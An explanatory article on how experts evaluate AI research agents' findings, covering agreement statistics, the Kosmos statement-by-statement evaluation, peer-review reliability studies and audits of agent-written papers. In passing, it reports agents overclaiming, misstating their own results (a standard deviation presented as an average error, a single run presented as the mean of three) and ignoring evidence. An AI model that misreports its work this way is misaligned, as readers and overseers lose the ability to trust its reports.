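# How human experts judge the scientific findings of AI research agents

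## What experts are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

An AI research agent is a system built on language models that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as searching for papers, writing and running code on a dataset, and writing up what it found. Developers often call such a system an AI scientist. Software can check some of this work automatically, such as whether code runs or a mathematical proof is valid. Most scientific findings have no such check, so the people who build and study research agents ask human experts to read and judge the output. The results depend heavily on which question the experts answered and how the researchers counted the answers.

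### From a dataset to a stated mechanism

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe an agent that analyses data. Starting from a dataset, a group of language models proposes a hypothesis, plans a test, writes and runs Python code, fixes mistakes and draws a conclusion. The experiments are computations on existing data and involve no laboratory work. Other agents, such as Kosmos, also search the literature and work it into a longer report.

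In an invented example, an agent receives the age, sex and body weight of 300 mice, along with the activity of several thousand genes in each mouse's liver. It fits a regression, which estimates how much a gene's activity changes with age when other variables are held fixed, and reports that one gene is 20% less active in old mice than in young ones. It then searches the literature and writes that an earlier paper linked this gene to clearing damaged proteins from cells. It concludes that livers age because the gene becomes less active and damaged proteins build up.

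An expert can split this report into statements, which are single sentences that can be checked one at a time. Each needs different evidence. The expert can check the 20% figure by rerunning the code, and the sentence about damaged proteins by reading the earlier paper. Neither check helps much with the conclusion, because nobody measured damaged protein in these 300 livers. The conclusion is an interpretation, a claim about what the results mean that goes beyond what the data or the earlier paper literally show.

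### Five questions about one report

An expert who reads the mouse report could answer at least five questions about it.

- Is it correct? The gene is 20% less active in the old mice, or it isn't. The earlier paper made the link, or it didn't.
- Was the analysis sound? Old mice tend to be heavier. If the agent holds body weight fixed, it removes any effect that age has by way of weight; if it doesn't, the 20% may partly reflect fat. This is an analysis choice, a decision that could reasonably have gone another way, and the code runs without error in both cases.
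- Does the conclusion follow? Every number can be right and every choice defensible while the conclusion is still stronger than the evidence allows. The usual word for this is overclaiming.
- Is it new? To answer, the expert has to know the literature on this gene, or go and search it.
- Is it interesting? Perhaps hundreds of genes weaken with age and one more makes no difference to anybody.

The answers can come apart in almost any combination. A false finding can be new, and a correct one can be dull.

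Review forms often blur these questions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reprints the six criteria that *Nature* gives its reviewers. Validity, the robustness of the conclusions, the reporting of methods and the statistics are separate criteria. But the criterion headed "originality and significance" covers only whether the results are of immediate interest to many people, so a reviewer who follows the wording literally rates interest instead of originality.

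When researchers do keep the questions separate, the answers differ. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had scientists grade two AI-written papers addressing research questions that the scientists had just spent months on. One paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, 2 for quality and 1 for clarity. Its overall score was 2 out of 6, a clear rejection, and a reader who saw only that score would not know that originality was the paper's best feature. In their summary of the reviews, Kirgis and colleagues list conclusions that "did not follow from the evidence" under quality, so this form combines the second and third questions in one score.

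Another property is surprise, which Agarwal and colleagues deliberately separate from interest. They call a result surprising if seeing the data moves someone from leaning towards one answer to leaning towards the other. They chose not to make interestingness their agent's target, partly because human scientists disagree about it so much.

### Acceptance and agreement

Studies of AI research tend to report both an acceptance rate and a measure of agreement. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that experts judge correct or sound. Agreement is how often two experts give the same judgement of the same item. Readers easily confuse the two, but one can be high while the other is low.

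The acceptance rate doesn't show how much experts agree. If two experts judge ten statements and both accept only statement 1, the acceptance rate is 10% and agreement is 100%. If instead the first expert rejects only statements 1 and 2, and the second rejects only statements 3 and 4, each accepts 80% of the statements. That sounds like a good result for the agent, but the experts disagree about every statement that either of them rejected.

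Raw agreement in the second case is still 60%, the minimum for two experts who each accept 80% of the items. Each rejects only 20%, so they can disagree on at most 40%. If each accepts 95%, the minimum rises to 90%. A high acceptance rate therefore keeps raw agreement high whether or not the experts can tell good statements from bad ones, which is the main reason statisticians correct agreement for chance.

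Neither number establishes truth, of course. Two experts who learned the same mistaken fact will agree with each other perfectly.

### The agreement statistics

For two raters who answer yes or no, raw agreement is

P = (items where both say yes + items where both say no) / all items.

Cohen's kappa compares P with the agreement that the raters would reach if each handed out labels at random while keeping the same personal share of yeses. Write y₁ and y₂ for those two shares. Then

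κ = (P − E) / (1 − E), where E = y₁y₂ + (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse. Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same shape but a different idea of chance. With y as the average of y₁ and y₂,

AC1 = (P − G) / (1 − G), where G = 2y(1 − y).

The difference becomes very large when nearly all the items get the same label. Suppose two raters judge 100 statements as follows.

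| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 90 | 5 |
| First rater: no | 5 | 0 |

Raw agreement is 90%. Each rater says yes 95% of the time, so E = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. For AC1, G = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.89. A report on these hundred judgements could accurately describe agreement as slightly worse than chance, using kappa, or close to perfect, using AC1.

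As yeses come to dominate, E rises towards 1 while G falls towards 0. Kappa therefore counts nearly all the agreement as chance, while AC1 corrects for almost nothing and stays close to the raw agreement. Gwet's reasoning is that raters guess only on hard items, and that very lopsided labels suggest few items were hard. Gwet's 2008 article, listed among AgreeStat's *research papers*, is about reliability "in the presence of high agreement".

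Statisticians call the low value the kappa paradox. It seems informative here, though people often treat it as a defect of kappa. The raters in the table above rejected ten statements between them but never the same one, so their ratings don't help find the bad statements, and the low kappa reflects this. The 90% or 0.89 is the useful number for predicting whether a second expert would also say yes to a typical statement. Readers can assess both if a study prints the full table.

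Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike these simple forms of kappa and AC1, it can be used with any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. For the table above, it is also about −0.05. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) uses the convention that an alpha of at least 0.8 is reliable and one of at least 0.67 is tentative.

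The intraclass correlation measures the reliability of numerical scores. It is the variance between items divided by the total variance of the ratings, so it shows how much of the variation reflects the things judged rather than the judges or noise. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why do reviewers disagree?* that a value of 0.75, the usual mark of good reliability, means that differences between grant applications account for 75% of the variation in scores. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation drops when the items are similar. If all the applications are about equally good, most of the variation left is noise, and the correlation approaches zero even when reviewers give similar scores.

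Many papers also label these numbers using a scale for kappa that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, a study of checklists for clinical trials, lists the bands: 0.00 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Some authors now apply the same labels to AC1, which makes the higher ones much easier to reach.

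### Forty-five scientists judge human and AI reviewers

The study by Kim and colleagues shows the paradox in real data. Its experts judged criticisms of papers in peer review, not research findings. The study is still useful here because the same scientists judged human and AI work on the same form, question by question.

The researchers took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with their reviews by human referees. They had three AI agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging these criticisms, each working on papers in a familiar field. They first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant,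 they also judged whether it came with enough evidence.

On the average paper, the experts judged 92.3% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. On significance, however, all three agents scored higher than the best human. The share of criticisms that passed all three tests at the top level was 60.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.2% for the best human. The survey told the experts which reviews came from AI, which could have pushed their ratings either way.

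For 27 of the papers a second scientist repeated the judgements, which gives the agreement figures.

| Question | Criticisms judged twice | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? (human-written) | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Correct? (AI-written) | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Significant? (all) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? (all) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

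Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because most criticisms were labeled correct, and by that measure they call agreement on correctness almost perfect. But the kappa of 0.12 for human-written criticisms deserves more attention. If the two experts in each pair were about equally strict, the published figures imply that at least one expert called roughly 98 of the 568 human-written criticisms incorrect, and that both did so for only about 11. For AI-written criticisms, the same calculation gives about 67 that at least one expert called incorrect and about 25 that both did. The experts mostly agreed on which criticisms were correct but had much more trouble agreeing on which were incorrect, especially when a human had written them.

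One plausible reason for the gap is that AI reviewers make errors that are easy to verify. In 37 written remarks, experts complained that an agent had declared something missing from a paper that contained it. One agent said that a study of air pollution had ignored a known bias, and the expert replied with the line numbers where the study corrected for it. The form may also have added noise. Experts had to mark a criticism incorrect if they had even slight doubts about it or found its wording unclear, and they had no training session, so two careful experts could easily have applied different standards.

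Raw agreement drops to about 60% on significance, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it is the most subjective of the three questions. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Significance had three possible answers while the other questions had two, which by itself lowers raw agreement. Measured by kappa, agreement on significance (0.31) is about the same as on correctness over all criticisms (0.28) and well above agreement on evidence (0.12).

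The experts' remarks help explain why significance is hard to judge. Their most common complaint about the AI reviewers (54 remarks) was that they did not know what a field treats as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details of its statistical fits. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the point irrelevant, because the collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. Whether a correct criticism matters depends on such customs, and experts don't all agree about them.

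### How well ordinary reviewers agree

Low agreement about AI-generated research would mean little if experts agreed just as poorly about human research. By and large they do.

The best-known evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), and the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. According to Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), commentators soon pointed out that two committees deciding at random would have agreed on roughly 64% of the papers.

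Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%), compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. Again, about half of the papers accepted by one committee (50.6%) would have been rejected by the other. Some of the disagreements were close. The rate falls to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance is counted as consistent with a rejection, and a borderline rejection as consistent with an ordinary acceptance. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

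The two committees agreed least about the top papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and had three in common, only 8% better than chance. Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81 to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and that greater expertise made no difference. Rejecting poor work seems to be much easier than ranking good work, which matters for anyone who wants experts to pick out an agent's best discovery.

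*Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review, in which agreement between reviewers had an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17.

Agreement was lowest in a study of grant review. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written critiques, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

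This result is weaker evidence that peer review is arbitrary than people have since claimed, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding and the reviewers were comparing strong proposals with each other. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, used 2,076 NIH applications from the whole range of quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer. When they kept only the best two-thirds or so of the same applications, the estimate fell to exactly zero. This is the kappa paradox in another statistic, and it applies equally to an AI agent whose outputs are nearly all acceptable, or whose developers discard the bad ones before the experts see them.

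The largest recent dataset gives a slightly lower figure than the full NIH range. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised the correlations to between 0.50 and 0.65. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so harsh or erratic individuals were not the main problem. Reviewers the funders had chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed somewhat more than general panel members did, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. Studies of AI research usually recruit specialists too, but this does not necessarily make the ratings more consistent.

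Discussion raises agreement, but perhaps not in a useful way. In the figures that Carnes and Pier present, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 within a panel but −0.05 between panels, which is no better than chance. When experts confer before they rate an agent's output, their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what another group would decide.

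Disagreement between reviewers can be useful. In the study by Kim and colleagues, only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another human's review of the same paper, so authors learned about more faults from two reviewers than from either alone. But disagreement also makes a single expert's verdict a less reliable standard for judging other methods. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) puts typical correlations between grant reviewers at 0.2 to 0.4 and points out that this limits how closely any other method can match them. The limit is higher than the correlation itself. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, a perfect measure of the quality they both perceive would correlate with either reviewer's scores at the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55.

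## Checking an AI research report statement by statement

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most specific accuracy figures for an AI research agent. Edison Scientific, a company in San Francisco, built the agent, which is also called Kosmos. The researchers split three of its reports into statements and had scientists check 102 of them, with one expert judging each statement. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate. That figure averages the results of three different tests, and the test of interpretations covered only 19 statements.

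### How Kosmos produces a report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out which metabolic changes protect the brains of cooled mice. The system then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Some go to an agent that writes and runs analysis code, and others go to an agent that searches for and reads papers. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which its developers call a world model, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, in which the agents run 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

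At the end, Kosmos writes up its main findings. Each statement links to a paper or to a notebook, a file that holds code and its output. *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), Edison's launch announcement, presents these links as a main advantage because they let a reader trace any conclusion back to its source.

### The sample and the results

Mitchener and colleagues call the three reports representative but don't explain how they chose them. The instructions to the experts describe the statements as a random sample. The paper's averages are three or four sections per report and about 25 claims per section, so three reports would hold 225 to 300 claims. The sample covers between a third and a half of them. The small number of reports is a bigger problem than the number of statements, because Kosmos can make different discoveries when it runs twice on the same objective.

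The researchers sorted the statements by origin. The report on cooled mice supplies an example of each type:

- Data analysis: the correlation between betaine and carnosine, two small molecules in the brain, fell from 0.910 to 0.744 and lost significance after the agent controlled for a third molecule.
- Literature: carnosine has specialised roles at the cell membrane.
- Interpretation: the link between betaine and carnosine reflects temperature and not the activation of certain neurons, because the neurons were active in both the cooled mice and the warm ones.

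Experts marked each statement as supported, refuted or unsure. They read the report for context but could not use the agent's code or the papers it cited, so they had to start from the data. This design is demanding but good, because a checker who reads someone else's code can easily repeat its mistakes. One expert recalculated a correlation that Kosmos had reported as very strong, found that it was weak and not significant, and concluded that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

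The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in the table below are derived from them. They are the only whole numbers that add up to 102 and round to the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported (derived) | Rate | 95% interval (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74 to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64 to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36 to 77% |
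| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71 to 86% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which behaves well in small samples. For a share p of n statements, and with z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The true acceptance rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from just over a third to just over three-quarters. Two more acceptances would have raised the observed rate from 58% to 68%. The experts accepted 70 of the 83 other statements, and chance alone is not a very good explanation for the difference. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The range and the test both treat the statements as independent, but statements from one report share a dataset and may share an evaluator, so the real uncertainty is larger.

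The overall rate also depends on the mix of statements. It would have been 75% with equal numbers of each type, and about 71% if half of the statements had been interpretations and a quarter had come from each of the other two types. Rodriques and Hinks write that 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" are accurate, but more than half of the 102 statements reported the result of a computation, and more than a quarter restated other scientists' findings. The interpretations come closest to what most people would call conclusions, and experts accepted 58% of them.

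Even at 79.4% accuracy, a section with 25 claims would contain about five that an expert rejects. The evaluation gave every statement equal weight, although a wrong correlation early in the argument can invalidate the rest of it and a wrong aside does little harm.

### Each type had its own standard

In the main text, Mitchener and colleagues say that experts accepted a statement if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. These criteria cover two of the three types of statement. The full instructions, in the paper's supplement, give a quite different rubric for the third type, interpretations.

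Experts tried to replicate each data-analysis statement with their own Python code and submitted the notebook with a written explanation. Their numbers did not have to match exactly, as long as the analysis addressed the statement's central idea. They could mark a statement refuted only if their analysis contradicted it. If the result was unclear or insignificant, or they did not know how to do the analysis, they could answer "unsure".

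Experts checked each literature statement by doing their own search. They had to reject a statement if any part was obviously wrong, but could accept it if some parts had support and others were inconclusive. The expert who checked the claim about carnosine at the membrane rejected it. The expert agreed that carnosine binds metals, but pointed out that it dissolves in water, which makes a special role in the membrane less likely, and found little evidence for another part of the claim.

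Under this rubric, a statement would pass if the literature supported it, even if the paper that Kosmos cited did not. The experts' own evidence could also be limited. For one accepted statement, about peptides that block a signalling pathway, the expert mentioned multiple experimental models but gave only one paper, listed twice.

To judge an interpretation, experts read a summary of the relevant results, which they were told to assume was correct, and decided whether the statement was a "logically reasonable inference" from the report and that summary. They did no analysis themselves. The statement about temperature passed because both groups of mice had the same neurons activated and differed mainly in temperature. It would have passed even if Kosmos had miscalculated the levels of betaine and carnosine.

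The three rates are therefore not directly comparable. The rates for data and literature estimate how often a statement is correct, while the rate for interpretations estimates how often a conclusion follows if the statements it depends on are correct. For an interpretation that depends on a single data-analysis statement, the chance that the data statement holds up is about 85.5%, and the chance that the interpretation is then reasonable is about 57.9%. If the two kinds of error are independent, both hold 49% of the time. The chance would be lower for an interpretation that depends on several results.

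But the interpretation rubric may also have been harsher than the others in one respect. Experts could not look for missing evidence, so a thin summary could count against a correct statement. In the only rejected interpretation printed in the supplement, about fatty acids in cooled brains, the expert ended by saying that there was not enough information. Another expert might have answered "unsure". The published data don't show whether the leniency about premises or the strictness about missing evidence had the larger effect. The gap of about 25 points between interpretations and the other types reflects how experts answered these forms, but it doesn't measure how much less often Kosmos's interpretations are true.

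### Unsure answers and missing second opinions

Mitchener and colleagues reviewed every "unsure" answer to find out whether the expert couldn't do the analysis or the statement was malformed or incomplete. If the problem was the statement, they clarified it or supplied more information and asked the same evaluator for a definite verdict. They don't report how many statements they handled this way or what they did when the expert couldn't do the analysis.

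Some clarification was reasonable, since a sentence taken out of a report can lose its meaning. But a malformed statement is also a fault in the report. A customer who reads an ambiguous sentence has nobody to clarify it, yet the published rate counts the clarified version in Kosmos's favor if the expert accepted it. With only 19 interpretations, changing one verdict moves that rate by more than five percentage points.

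The methods describe no second rater for any statement, and the paper contains no agreement figures, so readers cannot tell how many of the 21 rejected statements another expert would also have rejected. The number could be low, because the experts in the study by Kim and colleagues often disagreed about which criticisms were incorrect.

The independence of the experts is also unclear. The abstract calls them independent scientists, but the paper's list of contributions names ten co-authors who provided "scientific evaluation of Kosmos output", including one employee of Edison and one researcher affiliated with FutureHouse, which spun out Edison. Mitchener and colleagues do not say whether these ten judged the 102 statements, answered the separate survey described below, or did both.

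The experts were also told in the instructions that they were evaluating an AI scientist. The evaluation included no statements from human-written reports, so it doesn't show how often the same experts would reject a competent colleague's statements. The 57.9% figure could therefore mean that Kosmos interprets results badly or that experts often reject other people's interpretations.

The developers, Mitchener and colleagues, give two explanations for the low rate. The first is that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. This may well be true, but it fits the rubric poorly, because experts had to judge whether an inference was reasonable, not whether it was worth making. The second, which they draw from the evaluators' remarks, is that Kosmos makes excessively strong claims. This is more convincing, because a test of inference should detect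 overclaiming.

### Seven academic groups rate the findings

Mitchener and colleagues used a separate survey of seven academic groups to assess whether findings were new or valuable, which the statement check did not cover. The groups supplied research objectives, Edison ran Kosmos for them, and the groups evaluated its output after 5, 10 and 20 cycles.

The survey asked each group how many of a report's findings it considered valuable or significant. It then asked how long the lab would have taken to produce such findings without AI, and how many full-time employees would have worked on them. The last two questions were about depth of reasoning and novelty, with four possible answers each.

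| | Depth of reasoning | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Shallow ideation based on surface-level observations | Little novel insight, mostly restatement of known information |
| Second | Light reasoning with a straightforward connection of ideas/observations | Moderate novelty; extends existing knowledge in meaningful ways |
| Third | Moderate depth of reasoning involving several connected steps | Largely novel with minor connections to existing knowledge |
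| Highest | Deep multi-step reasoning requiring synthesis across multiple ideas | Completely novel insight with little precedent |

After 20 cycles, the groups rated the findings as moderately to completely novel and the reasoning as moderate to deep. The number of valuable findings rose with the number of cycles. On average, the groups estimated that the work in a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months, about twice their estimate for a 5-cycle run.

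The ratings are weak evidence of how deep or novel a typical Kosmos finding is, because the group answered those questions only for findings it had already picked out as valuable. A scientist who has just called a finding valuable is unlikely to add that it mostly restates known information. Three of the four answers on the novelty scale describe at least moderate novelty, so someone choosing at random would usually give a favourable rating.

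The survey also had no comparison group, since nobody rated findings from a human analyst or another AI system on the same scales. The respondents were collaborators who had provided the data and the questions, and several became co-authors. They knew enough to recognise a useful result, but they also had a reason to hope for one. Rodriques and Hinks say that the evaluation of the shallower runs was blinded, which makes the increase with the number of cycles somewhat more credible than the absolute ratings.

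The estimate of six months is uncertain. With seven answers and a standard deviation of 2.49 months, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 8.4 months. The survey had separate questions about staffing and elapsed calendar time, which can include weeks when nobody works on the project. The paper doesn't explain whether or how the researchers combined the answers.

Mitchener and colleagues also calculated the human time themselves, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. For an average run this gives 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. The calculation counts everything Kosmos did, useful or not, and more than half of the total is time for reading all 1,500 papers in full, which few scientists would do. Rodriques and Hinks themselves call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect",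 but as further evidence they point out that human researchers had needed about four months for each of three discoveries that Kosmos reproduced.

A count of valuable findings leaves out the worthless ones, and a 20-cycle run could easily contain more of both than a 5-cycle run. Rodriques and Hinks write that an agent is more likely to pursue spurious correlations in longer runs, and they expect a run's value to fall eventually if it becomes long enough. The survey had no question about the number of worthless findings, and the statement check did not compare runs of different lengths.

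Someone then has to tell the valuable findings from the rest, which Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of time and expertise. They also acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant. Based on their figures, if about half of the claims in a report come from data analysis, as in the sample, and redoing each one takes two hours, checking the data claims alone would take roughly 80 to 110 hours. An expert would not need to check them all, but choosing which ones to check also requires expertise.

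### Later checks of Kosmos and similar agents

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) published an outside check of Kosmos, *When AI Does Science*, in the same month as the original paper. They tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer by rebuilding each analysis and comparing the result with what randomly chosen genes would give. They judged one hypothesis well supported, one uncertain and one false.

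The uncertain hypothesis shows a weakness in checking data claims by replication. Kosmos proposed that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy. Nusrat and Nusrat found an association in data from 248 patients, with a p-value of 0.007. An expert using the Kosmos rubric could have marked the claim supported on that result alone. But 37% of random 12-gene sets had an effect at least as large, although only about 2% ranked patients as accurately. These 12 genes may therefore have no special connection to whatever in the tumours predicts recurrence.

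The other two verdicts are less secure than the evaluators suggest. The evaluators rejected a claim that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation, because 75.6% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. But the data covered only four cell lines, which can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance one time in twelve. Four cell lines are too few to support or refute the claim, and it would be fairer to criticize Kosmos for presenting the link as a discovery.

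The well-supported hypothesis involved two genes, and only one of them, CDO1, passed. Its activity had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the radiation response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 matched or exceeded that correlation. This would be strong evidence if Kosmos had chosen CDO1 before seeing the data, but it is much less surprising if Kosmos found the gene by searching through thousands in the same dataset. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that new data would make a better test. Their audit gives one supported, one uncertain and two unsupported results if we count claims instead of hypotheses.

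The Kosmos evaluation also did not test the links between statements and sources, because experts were told not to open them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined such links for other agents. Human annotators took 256 numbers from 18 papers that AI agents had written for a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, and traced them back to the agents' files. Of the 211 numbers left after excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 158 came from the result that the paper described, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 had no source there. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that software had already matched to a source, so 158 of 211 is not an estimate of how often such papers are right.

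As with the mixed-up mice, these errors attach a real number to the wrong thing. One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another presented the result of a single run as the mean of three. One paper gave a figure for the extra operations a quantum circuit needed, but the only matching number in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds. Searching the files for the number would not catch such mistakes, and according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a search like this accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

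Unlike the Kosmos evaluation, this audit measured agreement. Two annotators gave the same label to 93.8% of 48 numbers, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa had been 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels after a check against the written rules. When the same annotator labeled 20 earlier numbers a second time, only 75% of the labels matched the originals. The task was also much narrower than judging an interpretation, because the annotators only had to decide whether one of the three most likely sources for each number fitted. They needed written rules and revisions to agree even on that, so a single verdict on a biological mechanism deserves a good deal of caution.

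The results varied greatly between agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used software that confirms a number only when its source is clear. It traced 76% of the numbers from one OpenAI agent, 63% from another, and 8 to 17% from each of the other seven. These shares are lower limits, because the software misses about two-thirds of the numbers that a human can trace. But it missed them at about the same rate for different agents, so the difference between agents is probably real, and one agent's accuracy rate is a poor guide to another's.

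A 2026 study, covered in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, also examined how agents reach their conclusions, annotating every step of 619 scientific reasoning tasks. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made claims without any supporting evidence in 53%. An agent has more chances to slip at least once in a long task, so these figures can't be compared with the share of false statements in a finished report. The Kosmos evaluation could not detect this kind of fault, because an agent can ignore contrary evidence and still write a sentence that an expert accepts.

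Edison Scientific has since replaced the system that the experts evaluated. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call it "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos* and describe a successor that writes code, discusses the approach with scientists and responds to feedback while it works. They say the company's earlier work with research groups tested whether Kosmos's hypotheses matched human ones in depth and novelty, but the published survey included no human hypotheses to rate. They give no accuracy rate for the new version. Edison calls Kosmos "extremely difficult to benchmark" on a page about its agents and refers readers to the technical report. Meanwhile, the company has announced an agreement to deploy Kosmos across Pfizer's drug research and development.

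## Expert review of AI literature summaries

The experts who checked Kosmos's literature statements did their own searches and accepted 82.1% of the statements. Few readers of an AI summary have time for such searches. They usually get a draft with links to its sources, and they keep, correct or delete what it contains. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, measured this kind of review in an office that routinely does it.

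### Two reviewers and 507 findings

The University of Illinois Chicago runs a training programme for early-career medical researchers and has to document what their work led to, such as a new treatment guideline or a change in the law. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models compiled records for ten of these researchers. It searched five research databases and the open web, looked for a source for each finding and summarised each practical benefit in one sentence. Two staff members then independently reviewed all 507 findings.

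Reviewer A accepted 85.4% of the findings unchanged, edited 4.5% and rejected 10.1%. Reviewer B accepted 81.9%, edited 3.7% and rejected 14.4%. Both reviewers kept 414 findings (81.7%), with or without edits.

The two reviewers' kappa was 0.43 on whether to keep or reject a finding, and 0.35 when accepting and editing counted as different answers. Arvan and colleagues call this fair to moderate agreement. The reviewers gave the same keep-or-reject verdict on 87.8% of the findings, but of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 31. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, the experts agreed much less often on the bad items than on the good ones.

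The published counts also make it possible to compare plain facts about a researcher with claims about the benefits of the research.

| Type of finding | Findings | Both kept | One rejected | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles, career, media, grants | 333 | 293 (88%) | 28 | 12 |
| Practical benefits | 174 | 121 (70%) | 34 | 19 |

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 92% of the facts and 80% of the claimed benefits. They rejected more of the benefits, but after correction for chance, their agreement was about the same for both, with a kappa of about 0.4, assuming they were equally strict.

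Few of the rejections involved invented facts. Of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, 33 cited a weak source, 8 cited none and 4 had a broken or mismatched link, which Arvan and colleagues consider the closest the agent came to hallucination. Another 22 did not show a completed benefit, for example because they described ordinary patient care, and 16 credited a researcher with work in which they had only a minor role. The rest were in the wrong category or irrelevant.

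Reviewers took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, compared with the 15 hours that staff estimate for compiling a record by hand. With a median of 44.5 findings per researcher, this leaves about 19 seconds to judge each one, including opening the source, as the instructions required. That is enough time to see whether a web page is about the right person, but not whether a medical paper supports a claim about the cost of a treatment, so the acceptance rate for benefits probably depends partly on trust.

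### What the agent left out

The reviewers could add findings that the agent had missed, but they added none. This doesn't show that the records were complete. A reviewer working from the agent's list will notice a gap only if they already know the missing fact or search for it, and the agent was supposed to save them that search. The developers had also told the agent to propose too much rather than too little, so the reviewers mostly deleted findings.

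Arvan and colleagues therefore tested the agent's searches separately, using researchers' profile pages. For five researchers, a person also searched without AI. The team checked every page that either search returned and found 33 genuine profiles. The person and the agent each found 27 of them (82%), and each missed six that the other found. For the other five researchers, the person used a general AI chatbot and found 85% of 46 profiles, while the agent found 76%. Most of that gap came from Google Scholar, which the agent could not search.

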